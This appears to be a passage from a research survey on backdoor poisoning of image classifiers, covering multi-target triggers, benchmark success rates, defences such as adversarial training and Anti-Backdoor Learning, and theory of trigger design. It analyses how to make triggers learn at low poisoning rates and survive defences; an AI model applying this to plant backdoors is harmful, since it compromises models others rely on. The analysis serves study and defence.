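Most backdoor attacks make the model assign every triggered image to one class, which the attacker fixes before training. Some attackers would want to choose among several classes. Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, give the example of an intruder in a company where face recognition controls the doors and each manager's office opens for a different face. To enter several offices, the intruder must pass for several people.

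### What can decide the target

An all-to-all attack uses one trigger and leaves the choice to the image's true class, since a triggered image of class y goes to class y + 1. Every class is then a target, but from any given image the attacker can reach only one of them. To reach N classes from the same image, the attacker needs N versions of the trigger, T_1 to T_N, and a network f that satisfies

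$$f(T_k(x)) = t_k \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, N$$

where t_k is the k-th target class. The versions can be unrelated triggers, or they can come from one family and differ in a single setting, such as the key picture, the frequency of a wave or the strength. A code is more economical. If the trigger consists of b small marks and each mark has two possible forms, the marks can stand for 2^b classes, so ten marks are enough for 1,000 classes.

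The table shows which of these methods the main multi-target studies have tested with whole-image triggers. These studies have tested codes and graded strengths only with patches.

| Family | True class decides | A different pattern for each target | A different strength for each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended pattern | Tested | Tested in a variant that hides the pictures with a trained network | Possible in principle |
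| Sinusoidal signal | Tested | Tested with two frequencies | Possible in principle |
| Reflection | Possible in principle | Possible in principle, with a set of pictures for each target | Possible in principle |
| Warping field | Tested | Possible in principle, with a field for each target | Possible in principle |

Reflections look like the hardest case. The networks in the original attack seem to have responded to many reflections they had never seen, so they probably learned a feature that most reflections share. If two sets of reflections had different targets, that feature would not be enough, and the network would have to distinguish the sets by their content. It might be easier to give blurred reflections one target and doubled reflections another.

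A single network could also have difficulty distinguishing several warping fields. Nguyen and Tran used eight different fields, but trained a separate network for each. Suppose an attacker used one field for one target class and the same field with every shift reversed for another. Interpolation would soften the image by the same amount in the same places under both fields, so a network that relied on the pattern of soft and sharp areas could not distinguish them.

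### When the true class decides

In an all-to-all attack, the network has to label digits normally when the trigger is absent and move every label up by one when it is present. On MNIST, the all-to-all network of Gu and colleagues misclassified 0.48% of clean digits and failed to give the shifted label to only 0.56% of triggered ones. Because the two rates are so close, most failures on triggered digits probably came from misclassifying the digit rather than failing to detect the trigger. Nines had the highest error rate in both cases, at 0.99%.

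When the attack made the network label one digit as another, the error never exceeded 0.09%. The network can then output the target digit whenever it detects the trigger, however badly written the original digit is.

In the same paper's traffic-sign experiments, the triggered output also depends on the true class. Gu and colleagues put a yellow square on signs from three classes and relabelled each sign at random with one of the two wrong classes. The backdoored network classified at most 1.9% of the triggered signs in any class correctly. A network that always gave the same answer would have been right for one of the classes, so the output must have depended on the sign's class. Random labels only disrupt the classifier and don't let the attacker pick a target.

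Nguyen and Tran repeated the all-to-all test with warps. If a network recognises the trigger and the true class independently, the all-to-all success rate should be roughly the clean accuracy multiplied by the all-to-one success rate. The last column gives this product.

| Data set | Clean accuracy | All-to-one success | All-to-all success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.44% | 99.86% | 95.90% | 99.3% |
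| CIFAR-10 | 94.43% | 99.55% | 93.36% | 94.0% |
| GTSRB | 99.39% | 98.78% | 98.31% | 98.2% |
| CelebA | 78.73% | 99.33% | 78.58% | 78.2% |

(The clean accuracies are those of the all-to-all networks.)

On three of the four data sets, the product is within one percentage point of the measured rate. On CelebA, the all-to-all attack succeeds 78.58% of the time, compared with 99.33% for the all-to-one attack, but the network classifies only 78.73% of clean faces correctly. It almost always detects the warp, but it has to identify the correct class before it can output the next one, a step that an all-to-one attack can skip.

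MNIST is the exception, at 3.4 points below the product. Its all-to-all network also classified only 94.34% of images with jittered fields correctly, compared with 98.20% for the all-to-one network, so it seems to have been worse at distinguishing the attacker's warp from a disturbed one. Nguyen and Tran attribute the generally lower rates to a target that varies from image to image, but that doesn't explain why the drop was larger for ten digits than for 43 types of traffic sign.

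The all-to-all networks passed the same defence tests as the all-to-one networks. With Neural Cleanse, this is to be expected for any type of trigger, because an all-to-all attack doesn't send all images to the same class.

### Two signals and their overlap

Barni and colleagues tested two target classes at once while keeping the labels correct. On MNIST, they added the ramp to some of the fives and the triangle to some of the nines, both at a strength of 30. The trained network then classified most other digits as five when they carried the ramp and as nine when they carried the triangle. With the ramp, it somewhat confused the two targets, which Barni and colleagues suspect was partly because the signals are similar.

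The cosine measures how similar two signals v and w are in shape:

$$\cos(v,w) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} v(i,j)\,w(i,j)}{\|v\|\,\|w\|}$$

It is 1 for signals of the same shape and 0 for signals that don't overlap in this sense. The ramp and the triangle are identical in the left half of the image. Let u run from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right edge, and set the strength to 1. The ramp is then u everywhere, and the triangle is u up to the middle and 1 − u after it. The average of the ramp's square is 1/3, that of the triangle's square is 1/12, and that of their product is 1/8, so

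$$\cos = \frac{1/8}{\sqrt{1/3 \times 1/12}} = 0.75$$

These averages also suggest that adding the ramp should cause more confusion than adding the triangle. If the network detects the triangle with a weighted sum that uses the triangle itself as weights, the triangle scores 1/12 and the ramp scores 1/8, so the ramp activates the triangle's detector one and a half times as strongly as the triangle does. With a ramp detector built the same way, the ramp scores 1/3 and the triangle only 1/8. The ramp is the case in which Barni and colleagues report confusion.

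A network can do better than these simple detectors. At the right edge the ramp adds 30 levels and the triangle adds none, a clear difference on a black background. The overlap also comes entirely from average brightness. Subtracting each signal's mean leaves the ramp antisymmetric about the centre and the triangle symmetric, so the cosine falls to zero. This may be why the confusion was only slight.

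For the traffic signs, Barni and colleagues used waves with six and three cycles. Multiplying the two gives

$$\sin(6\theta)\sin(3\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos(3\theta) - \cos(9\theta)\right]$$

where θ runs from 0 to 2π across the image. Both cosines complete whole cycles and sum to zero, so the waves have no overlap. The table compares the results with those of the networks that had only one target. All the figures are again averages over the seven most easily attacked classes.

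| Target sign | Wave for this target | Other target in the network | Test strength 40 | Test strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (class 1) | 6 cycles | None | 79% | 83% |
| Speed limit (class 1) | 6 cycles | Class 7 | 80% | 90% |
| Prohibition (class 7) | 6 cycles | None | 83% | 93% |
| Prohibition (class 7) | 3 cycles | Class 1 | 56% | 67% |

The speed-limit target lost nothing when the network also had to learn a second target. The prohibition sign lost about 26 points, but its wave had also changed from six cycles to three. If the power in natural images falls off roughly as 1/f², a photograph has about four times as much power at three cycles as at six, and a wave of the same strength stands out half as well. The three-cycle wave may therefore simply be a worse trigger. Training a network with that wave and no second target would test this.

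Sinusoidal triggers could support many more target classes. On a 32 by 32 pixel image, waves running across with 1 to 15 complete cycles are orthogonal to each other, and waves running down provide another 15. Barni and colleagues say the extension to more targets is immediate, but they tested only two.

### One trigger at several strengths

One-to-N, an earlier attack by Xue and colleagues, selects the target by the strength of the trigger, even though two strengths of the same trigger have a cosine similarity of 1, the greatest possible overlap. Hou and colleagues describe the trigger as a small square in the bottom right corner whose pixels change by a different amount for each target.

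Hou and colleagues had no access to the original code and wrote their own version. With four targets, it succeeded on 99.61% of MNIST images, 87.35% of CIFAR-10 images and 76.34% of GTSRB images. In *SFIBA*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) averaged the success rate over all the classes in each data set. Their One-to-N networks reached 60.78% on CIFAR-10, 14.02% on GTSRB and 11.64% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Multiplying these rates by the number of classes gives the equivalent of about 6, 6 and 12 targets that work every time. Both groups were comparing One-to-N with their own attacks, so its inventors might have achieved higher success rates.

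The decline makes sense because more targets share the same brightness range. With ten targets spread over 250 grey levels, neighbouring strengths are 25 levels apart, and with 100 targets they are 2.5 levels apart.

A whole-image wave would probably support fewer target classes. In the simplified calculation for the 2019 wave, a strength of 20 shifted the detector's sum by about 7.5 standard deviations, so strengths of 10 and 20 would be about 3.75 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them would give the wrong answer about 3% of the time. That is accurate enough for two targets, but ten strengths in the same range would be too close together to distinguish reliably. The attacker would also no longer be able to make the signal stronger at test time, since a stronger signal would select a different class.

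### A hidden picture for each target

For each of N target classes, Hou and colleagues take M photographs of that class, convert them to greyscale and use each one as a trigger. Any of these M triggers should make the model classify an image as that class. The attack is dirty-label. The attacker has access to the whole training set but doesn't control the victim's training.

A trained network replaces the fixed blend ratio, taking a photograph and a trigger picture and outputting the poisoned image. A second network learns to recover the trigger picture from the poisoned image, and a third learns to tell poisoned images from clean ones. The training objective combines all three tasks, so the poisoned image has to contain the trigger picture and still look clean. Image-quality scores for four targets on CIFAR-10 imply that a typical pixel changes by only about 1.5 levels.

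With five targets and ten pictures for each, one network has to learn 50 triggers. The success rate was 99.88% on CIFAR-10 and 99.77% on GTSRB, and clean accuracy was within a percentage point of an unpoisoned network's. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, five targets with two pictures each gave 98.80%. With one picture each, the published rate there is only 6.20% for two targets, although it is 94.20% for four and 97.20% for five. Hou and colleagues don't comment on the low figure, which could be a failed run or a misprint.

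Removing the recovery network cut the success rate with four targets on CIFAR-10 from 99.70% to 11.08%, presumably because nothing else in training strongly pushed the hiding network to preserve the trigger pictures. With four targets on the ImageNet images, the success rate was 94.2% for grey trigger pictures but only 52.7% for coloured ones.

It is less certain that the victim's network learned 50 separate triggers. The hiding network is also trained to make the poisoned image resemble the trigger picture, which shows the target class, in the inner layers of another classifier. Adversarial examples can be made in much the same way, so these images might fool even an unpoisoned network. Hou and colleagues' definition requires an unpoisoned network to classify the images correctly, but their main results don't include a success rate for such a network. Their claim that a 2% poisoning rate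 is enough for several targets also goes beyond their experiment, which varied the rate for only one target.

### A separate place for every class

Yin and colleagues make every class a target by assigning each one a different combination of a small block of the image and one of the three colour channels. A CIFAR-10 image has room for four blocks of 8 by 8 pixels with gaps between them, giving 12 combinations for ten classes. Larger images give 48 combinations for GTSRB and 300 for the 100 ImageNet classes. The trigger slightly changes the amplitudes of the block's spatial frequencies, and only in horizontal or vertical detail, so that neighbouring blocks also differ in pattern.

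These triggers are local, so they provide little direct evidence about whole-image families, but they show what happens when different triggers share no values and therefore have zero overlap. An attacker who altered 3% of the training images, with no control over training, reached an average success rate of 99.72% on CIFAR-10 and 99.75% on GTSRB. For the 100 ImageNet classes, altering 2.5% was enough to reach 99.24%. Clean accuracy fell by at most about 1.5 points in these tests.

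Random shifts and mirroring during training could move a trigger into another class's block, which the gaps help prevent. On a CIFAR-10 image, the blocks occupy columns 0 to 7 and 16 to 23, and mirroring moves them into the gaps at columns 24 to 31 and 8 to 15. Triggers for different classes don't strictly need separate places, however. When Yin and colleagues put a horizontal and a vertical pattern in the same block and channel, each with its own target, the attacks still succeeded 90.8% and 89.2% of the time.

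The same comparison includes *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2024). According to Yin and colleagues, this attack represents classes by binary strings and requires precise knowledge of the victim's model. With a ResNet-18 and no random alteration of the training images, it reached 99.80% on the 100 ImageNet classes. It reached a lower 94.45% on CIFAR-10 because, they explain, its large patches are hard to fit on small images.

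The attack exploits the fact that poisoned images for one class can help backdoor others. Encoding each class as a combination of shared marks could explain this. Seven marks with two forms each can represent 100 classes, and each form then appears in about half of the poisoned images. If every class had an unrelated trigger, each trigger would appear in only a hundredth of them.

### Ten triggers in one network

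In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) put ten kinds of trigger into the same training set, each on its own share of the images. The ten included a blended pattern, the sinusoidal signal and a warp, but no reflections. All the attacks were dirty-label. In one version all the triggers shared a target class, in another each trigger had a randomly chosen target, and in a third every attack was all-to-all.

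The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10, averaged over two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. The total poisoning rate ranged from 10% (500 images per trigger) down to 0.2% (10 images per trigger).

| Trigger | Labels | 500 images | 50 images | 25 images | 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended pattern | Shared target | 99.61% | 95.59% | 82.09% | 52.38% |
| Blended pattern | Random target for each trigger | 99.73% | 88.48% | 70.83% | 48.40% |
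| Blended pattern | All-to-all | 82.80% | 29.65% | 16.85% | 8.70% |
| Sinusoidal signal | Shared target | 99.56% | 91.85% | 80.04% | 49.98% |
| Sinusoidal signal | Random target for each trigger | 99.45% | 89.08% | 77.63% | 54.60% |
| Sinusoidal signal | All-to-all | 87.85% | 28.40% | 14.00% | 7.00% |
| Warping field | Shared target | 98.01% | 73.05% | 23.19% | 5.43% |
| Warping field | Random target for each trigger | 96.80% | 48.61% | 11.54% | 3.53% |
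| Warping field | All-to-all | 84.65% | 17.50% | 5.35% | 2.20% |

With 500 images each, the triggers coexist easily, and giving them different targets barely weakens the whole-image triggers. The ten triggers are assigned targets at random from ten classes, so some will usually share a target, and the test covers perhaps six or seven distinct ones. The warp needs many more examples than the blended pattern or the wave. Li and colleagues attribute the failures at low poisoning rates to weak triggers, not to interference between them.

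The all-to-all results fall much faster. Li and colleagues suspect that the rotating labels disrupt the link between trigger and target. The small number of examples may be enough to explain the drop. If the network has to learn a separate rule for each true class, 50 images provide only about five examples per rule, and 10 images provide about one.

Two of the other triggers, a checkerboard patch and an adversarially altered version of it, do seem to interfere with each other. With a shared target and 500 images each, they succeeded 100% and 99.75% of the time. With random targets, the rates fell to 51.61% and 41.76%, which add up to 93.37%. One would expect this if the network could hardly distinguish the patches and sent about half of the images to each target.

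Li and colleagues also combined four triggers, including a patch and a warp, in one image. The combination worked at least 90% of the time, while the warp alone worked 21.37% of the time. A network trained on a combination can therefore respond, to some extent, to part of it. This would be a problem if the triggers were used as a code, because leaving out one mark should lead to a different class.

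### What limits the number of targets

Capacity doesn't appear to limit how many targets or triggers a network can learn at the scales tested so far. A ResNet-18 learned 100 targets with little loss of clean accuracy, and the networks with ten coexisting triggers kept a clean accuracy of about 95% or more. But a network can lose a backdoor when it learns triggers one after another. When Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 this way, the success rate of a one-pixel trigger fell from 91.85% to 40.95% after the next trigger and to 2.48% after the one that followed. Networks of the same kind held all ten triggers when they learned them together, so capacity can't explain the loss, and the order of training evidently matters.

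The number of images that must be poisoned is a firmer limit, especially for clean-label attacks. A dirty-label attacker can take images from anywhere in the training set, and 50 images for each of GTSRB's 43 classes would be about 5.5% of it. A clean-label attacker has to alter a share of the images in every target class. Barni and colleagues used a rate of 20% of the target class for traffic signs. At that rate, with 16 classes of equal size, two targets require altering 2.5% of the training set, and 16 targets require 20%.

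More efficient patterns would need fewer images, but they could bring back the problem of overlap. The one-pixel checkerboard of Yang and colleagues needed only 20 images, and the only other pattern with an equally high score is the same board with its colours swapped. A one-pixel shift turns one board into the other, so a victim who randomly shifts the training images would mix up their targets, even though the unshifted patterns are exact opposites and easy to separate.

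The cosine between two patterns is therefore only a rough guide to whether a network will confuse them. The ramp and the triangle have a high cosine but caused little confusion. Two reflections of different scenes may share almost no detail, yet a network that has learned to respond to reflections in general would treat them alike.

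## How easily networks learn each trigger (2021 to 2026)

The papers that introduced the four families used different data, labels and attackers, so their success rates don't show which trigger is easiest to learn. BackdoorBench tests attacks under the same conditions. For its 2022 edition, Wu and colleagues trained five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. The table gives attack success rates for PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18.

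| Trigger | Labels | 0.1% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended pattern | Changed | 56.11% | 94.88% | 99.92% |
| Sinusoidal signal | Correct | 41.27% | 83.40% | 98.27% |
| Patch | Changed | 1.23% | 74.73% | 95.03% |
| Warping field | Changed | 0.78% | 12.63% | 89.73% |

Every trigger works at a 10% poisoning rate, so the lower rates are more informative. The 2022 edition of *BackdoorBench* does not include reflections, but the July 2024 edition lists Refool, a reflection attack.

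### What explains the order

The strength of the triggers explains much of the order. The blended key is a Hello Kitty image mixed in at a ratio of 0.2, which visibly changes the images, as *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) points out. The wave has a strength of 40, twice that of the original traffic-sign attack. On a 32-pixel image, the wave's norm is about 905 grey levels per colour channel. If the key and the photograph typically differ by 90 levels, the blend changes a pixel by 18 levels and has a norm of about 580. The white 3-by-3 patch has a norm of about 380 on a grey background. If neighbouring pixels differ by 16 levels, a quarter-pixel warp changes a pixel by about 4 levels and has a norm of only about 130.

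These rough sizes match the order in the table except at the top, where the blend ranks above the wave despite being smaller. The labels probably explain this, because a network can classify the wave's correctly labelled images without learning the wave. The warp has another disadvantage besides its size. Wang, Chen and colleagues class it as a trigger that differs from image to image, whereas the key and the wave are the same in every image, and they argue that networks learn such fixed triggers easily.

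However, the warp's figures at low rates may understate how easily networks learn it. The BackdoorBench program chooses the warped images separately for each batch of 128, so a rate of 0.1% is about an eighth of an image per batch, and 0.5% is about two thirds. If the program rounds down, the network never saw a warped image at either rate. The jittered images also make the warp harder to learn by ruling out the easy traces. In the test with ten triggers in one network, by contrast, 50 warped images were enough for a success rate of 73.05%.

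The wave's 41.27% success rate at a poisoning rate of 0.1% may overstate how well the network learned the trigger. The network gave 42.34% of the striped test images their true label and put the remaining 16% or so into other wrong classes. Stripes of this strength evidently disturb recognition by themselves, and some images may have landed in the target class for the same reason. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) reports that reflections, warps and waves all needed a poisoning rate of 2% for a non-trivial success rate when the attacker could only alter the data. The benchmark's wave needed far less poisoning, perhaps because it was stronger.

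The benchmark also provides evidence for an upper limit, which the work of Barni and colleagues lacked. The target class holds a tenth of CIFAR-10, so at a poisoning rate of 10% every one of its training images carried the wave. Clean accuracy was then 84.48%, compared with 93.64% when half of those images carried it. The network had learned to treat the wave as a necessary feature of the target class. That class also makes up a tenth of the test images, so the nine-point loss means that the network misclassified nearly all of the class's clean images, if other classes were unaffected.

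### How early the network learns a trigger

In 2021, Li and colleagues published a defence called Anti-Backdoor Learning. According to Wu and colleagues, the loss on poisoned images falls much faster than on clean ones during the first passes through the data. The defence therefore picks out the training images whose loss falls fastest and then trains the network to get them wrong.

To find the cause, Wu and colleagues recorded the gradients (the directions and sizes of the changes that training makes to the weights) for five attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%. The five included the patch and the blended key but not the wave, the reflection or the warp. In early training, the average gradient of the poisoned images was much larger than that of the clean images. The poisoned images' gradients also varied less from image to image, relative to the size of their average, than those of the clean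 images.

A few poisoned images can outweigh many clean ones because they push the network's weights in the same direction. Suppose a batch contains 13 poisoned and 115 clean images, and each image pushes a certain weight up or down by one unit. The poisoned images share a trigger and a label, so their pushes agree and add up to 13 units. If the clean images push up or down at random, their sum is typically about √115, or 11 units. The poisoned images, a tenth of the batch, then have more influence on this weight than all the clean images combined. At a poisoning rate of 1%, however, the batch has only one poisoned image, and its single unit is small compared with the 11 units from the clean images.

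The benchmark's counts of forgetting events are consistent with this. An image is forgotten when the network classifies it correctly after one pass through the data and wrongly after the next. Networks often forgot poisoned images less than clean ones at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, but often forgot them more at 0.1% and 0.5%. So even backdoors that eventually work aren't always learned early. The blended key, for example, still succeeded more than half the time at 0.1%.

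Of the four families, the warp is the most likely exception to early learning. At a poisoning rate of 5% in the benchmark, Anti-Backdoor Learning reduced the success rates of the patch, the blended key and the wave to zero, but left the warp's at 95.20%. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, also found that the warp survived, with a success rate of 98.59% at the same poisoning rate. But in their tests the defence also left a small checkerboard patch at 94.28% and a blended Hello Kitty at 47.70%, so surviving the defence doesn't clearly distinguish the warp from other triggers.

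The defence also removed the warp completely in the benchmark at a 10% poisoning rate, and Pal and colleagues detected warped images fairly well by searching for low training loss. But the defence is a crude measure of learning speed. Wu and colleagues found that its selection of images was very unstable at low poisoning rates. When it removed the wave at 5%, it cut clean accuracy to 46.14%, so the network had lost much more than the backdoor.

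### Training against small changes

Adversarial training is a way of making a network less sensitive to small alterations. For every training image x_i, a program searches a permitted set B(x_i) of altered versions for the one with the highest loss, and the network trains on that version:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x_i' \in B(x_i)} L(x_i', y_i, \theta)$$

Gao, Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 images with either pixel training, which can change each pixel by at most ε, or spatial training, which moves pixels instead. The triggers were a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard patch, a blended Hello Kitty and a warp.

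Pixel training with ε = 4/255, about 4 grey levels, reduced the success rate of the blended key from 98.47% to 4.56%. The patch still worked every time at ε = 12/255 and failed only at 16/255, where clean accuracy had dropped to about 70%. Spatial training, even at its smallest setting, cut the patch's success rate to 3.03% with a clean accuracy of 84.21%, but it did little against the blended key. Both kinds of training suppressed the warp.

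A faint pattern over the whole image is vulnerable to pixel training because the permitted change is large relative to the pattern. Suppose the blended key changes a typical pixel by 18 levels. The program can weaken the pattern by 4 levels in a poisoned image and add 4 levels of it to a clean one. This cuts the typical difference between them from 18 levels to 10 across the image, so a detector that adds up the whole pattern loses almost half its signal. If the network still relies on the pattern, the program can also add it to thousands of clean images to push them towards the wrong class, which raises the loss. A patch that changes its pixels by 127 levels still differs by 119 after the same treatment.

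This calculation explains why the blend is weaker than the patch under pixel training, but it doesn't predict that a budget of 4 levels would suppress the blend almost completely. Searching for the worst alteration seems to matter. When Gao, Wu and colleagues instead added random noise that gave nearly the same clean accuracy, the blended key still succeeded 56.86% of the time. Random changes mostly cancel when a detector sums them over the image, while the search can align all of its changes with the pattern.

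With the patch and the attack of Turner and colleagues, which both kept the correct labels in this test, the success rate even rose as ε increased up to 12/255. This may be because pixel training makes the faint natural features of the target class less reliable, so the network depends more on a strong local mark.

The warp is vulnerable to pixel training because its changes are small. Where neighbouring pixels differ by 16 levels, a quarter-pixel shift changes a pixel by 4, and a program allowed to change each pixel by up to 4 levels can undo that entirely. It can't undo the change at a sharp edge, where neighbouring pixels may differ by 100 levels and the same shift would change a pixel by 25. Spatial training lets the program warp the image too, so it can move the pixels back.

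It is less obvious why spatial training also stops the patch, because a square moved slightly is still a square. If Gao, Wu and colleagues measure shifts on the scale from −1 to 1 that the WaNet program uses, their smallest setting allows shifts of about 0.4 pixels. At that distance, interpolation reduces the contrast of a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel to a fifth of its original level. A small checkerboard would then fade almost to grey, while the broad shapes in the Hello Kitty image would hardly change. A plain white square might survive spatial training better than the checkerboard did.

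Combining the two methods, with ε = 2/255, brought the success rates of all the tested triggers on CIFAR-10 below 6%. It also lowered average clean accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%.

### The best direction for a trigger

Size alone can't explain why some small triggers work well. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) ask which trigger works best for a given size. They treat each input as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel (or per feature of an inner layer) and assume two classes, 0 and 1. The attacker, who can change only the training data, picks each training point with probability ρ, adds the same vector η to it and labels it 0. They call the attack successful if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's errors on both clean and triggered inputs shrink at least as fast as an unpoisoned model's errors.

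Let r be the error from ordinary learning on the poisoned data set. Let h be the probability that a clean point lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length away from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction. If the trigger is long enough in relation to how far it points along the line between the two classes, the errors satisfy

$$\text{error on triggered inputs} \le \frac{r}{\rho} + C\left(\frac{h}{\rho}\right)^{a}, \qquad \text{error on clean inputs} \le \frac{r}{1-\rho} + C\left(\frac{h}{1-\rho}\right)^{a}$$

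where C and a depend on the loss function. More training data makes r smaller but leaves h unchanged. An attacker can reduce h with a longer trigger, or with one that points in a direction where clean data vary little. A low poisoning rate makes the first limit looser, and a high one makes the second looser.

The paper's simulation has two dimensions. Class 1 is centred on (−3, 0) and the target class on (3, 0). Both have a variance of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, or standard deviations of 1.73 and 0.71. If the attacker adds (0, 3) to points in class 1, their centre moves straight up by 3/0.71 = 4.2 standard deviations. A boundary halfway between the clean and triggered points then puts only 1.7% of each group on the wrong side.

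If the attacker adds (3, 0) instead, the trigger has the same length but moves points to the right. The separation is then only 3/1.73 = 1.7 standard deviations, and a halfway boundary puts 19% of each group on the wrong side. Clean points of class 1 are therefore misclassified more often than with a boundary at zero between the original classes, which would get only 4% of them wrong. A horizontal trigger would have to be 7.3 units long to match the upward trigger's separation. If the data don't vary vertically at all, even a tiny upward shift separates the two groups perfectly.

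For normally distributed classes with the same spread, the best trigger points along the direction of smallest variance. Its squared length must grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training points, because a clean model keeps improving with more data and the overlap between triggered and clean data has to shrink at the same pace. Going from 50,000 to a million images requires a trigger only about 13% longer.

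The simulation agreed with the theory. With 100 training points, a fifth of them poisoned, longer triggers had lower error rates, and vertical triggers worked best. But the classes differ only horizontally, so a vertical trigger both uses the direction of least variance and avoids the difference between the classes. Testing classes that differ along the direction of least variance would have separated the effects of these two advantages.

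To measure sensitivity to settings, Wu and colleagues varied the frequency of the sinusoidal signal in BackdoorBench while keeping its strength the same. This is in effect a better test of direction on real images, because waves with one to five whole cycles have exactly the same norm, but photographs vary less at higher frequencies. On CIFAR-10, with the whole target class poisoned, the attack success rate on a PreAct-ResNet18 rose from 48.31% at the lowest frequency to 83.22%, 90.11%, 97.16% and 97.18% at successively higher ones. A VGG-19 network showed the same trend. This also supports the earlier suspicion that the three-cycle wave in the two-target attack was simply a weaker trigger than the six-cycle one.

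The shape of a patch may matter for the same reason. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and mislabeled, the checkerboard of Gao, Wu and colleagues succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 74.73% for the benchmark's white square of the same size. The corners of photographs are often bright but rarely contain a tiny checkerboard. The two studies used different training settings, so the comparison only hints that shape matters.

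Of the four families, the theory fits the wave best, because the attacker adds the same values to every image. It fits the blended key less well, because blending also fades the photograph. Reflections and warps change each image differently. Wang, Kundu and colleagues nevertheless measured the warp on CIFAR-10 and found that it changed low-variance dimensions more, relative to their normal spread, than a patch did. They take this to confirm that the warp is more effective than the patch. In the benchmark, however, the patch was more effective, at 74.73% compared with 12.63% for the warp at a 1% poisoning rate.

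The conflict may come from a gap between what can be separated in principle and what a network learns from limited data. The bounds include the ordinary learning error r, which the theory assumes shrinks as fast as it would without poison. If a convolutional network needs many examples to find a trigger, r is large at a low poisoning rate, however well the trigger separates the data. Yang and colleagues encountered the same gap with the pattern they derived from the measured variation of CIFAR-10. The paper also leaves open what happens when ρ becomes very small, where the four families differ most clearly.

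### Convolutional networks and transformers

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images. They added the triggers at 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarged the images to 224 by 224. The table compares ViT-B/16 with the convolutional networks at a poisoning rate of 10%. The last column gives each network's clean accuracy with the blended backdoor, which indicates how well it learned the ordinary task.

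| Network | Patch | Blended pattern | Sinusoidal signal | Warping field | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 95.03% | 99.92% | 98.27% | 89.73% | 93.47% |
| VGG-19 | 95.93% | 99.12% | 99.80% | 88.90% | 90.17% |
| DenseNet-161 | 89.68% | 98.79% | 98.67% | 73.81% | 86.37% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 93.39% | 98.76% | 98.70% | 70.88% | 83.43% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 9.51% | 87.76% | 99.71% | 7.93% | 65.11% |
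| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 94.11% | 99.72% | 92.60% | not tested | 96.47% |

The transformer is clearly vulnerable, and it differs less from the PreAct-ResNet18 than some convolutional networks do. EfficientNet-B3 hardly learned the patch or the warp, but it also classified only about two thirds of clean images correctly. Its designers built it for larger images, and it may lose small details of a 32-pixel image in its first layers. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the patch succeeded on 83.98% of images with VGG-19 but only 3.29% with MobileNetV3, while the blended key succeeded on 89.53% with VGG-19 and 87.06% with MobileNetV3. The success of a pattern that covers the whole image depends much less on the choice of convolutional network, at least among those that learned the ordinary task well.

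The transformer did noticeably worse only on the wave trigger. This may be because pretraining had already taught it to recognise the target class, as in the tests by Pang and colleagues. Despite pretraining, poisoning the whole class reduced its clean accuracy from 96.56% to 87.01%. The drop was again roughly the share of one class, so fine-tuning had taught it to reject target-class images without the wave.

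Pretraining may also remove the difference in learning speed. After Anti-Backdoor Learning, the transformer's blended backdoor still had an attack success rate of 99.81%, and its clean accuracy was 96.88%. A pretrained network can classify most clean images correctly almost from the start of fine-tuning, so a fast drop in loss may no longer distinguish poisoned images from clean ones.

The best evidence that architecture matters comes from networks without pretraining. In the checkerboard study by Yang and colleagues, a small transformer trained from scratch learned the trigger much less well than four convolutional networks did. A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position, so it can learn a repeating pattern from all parts of an image at once. A transformer also applies the same weights to every patch, but it has to learn how details within each patch relate to one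 another. The small transformer also learned the ordinary task less well than the convolutional networks did.

Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images for ViT-B/16 also stretches one-pixel details in the trigger to about seven pixels wide. The transformer cuts its input into squares 16 pixels wide, so each square covers a width of only about 2.3 pixels in the original image. The enlargement may make the trigger easier or harder for the transformer to detect.

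Augmentation most clearly affects triggers with a fixed position, as Li, Zhai and colleagues showed with their corner square. The comparisons between architectures don't vary augmentation separately. Training the same transformer with and without pretraining, on the same poisoned images at the same size and with the same augmentation, would show how much each factor contributes. These contributions could differ between triggers, since the pretrained VGG-Face network in the 2017 experiments learned the noise key easily and the cartoon only with difficulty.

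## What a backdoored network has stored (2022 to 2026)

An attacker knows which picture or warp went into the training images, but the network may have stored only part of that pattern, or a cue that many other patterns share, rather than the whole pattern. Earlier tests gave mixed results. Wrong keys did not set off the blended backdoor of Chen and colleagues, but unfamiliar reflections apparently did set off Refool's. With plain training on warped images, networks learned the artifacts of warping.

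### Triggers that nobody planted

Measuring what poisoning adds requires knowing how an unpoisoned network responds to similar changes. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 networks trained on clean data for what they call natural backdoors, which are fixed transformations that make a network assign most images to one class, although a person would still see the original object. Forty of the networks classified images, and the rest processed text or computer code. The search found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every network. The best existing scanner found 65, all of them patches.

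For blended patterns, reflections and waves, the search used the general formula

$$T(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

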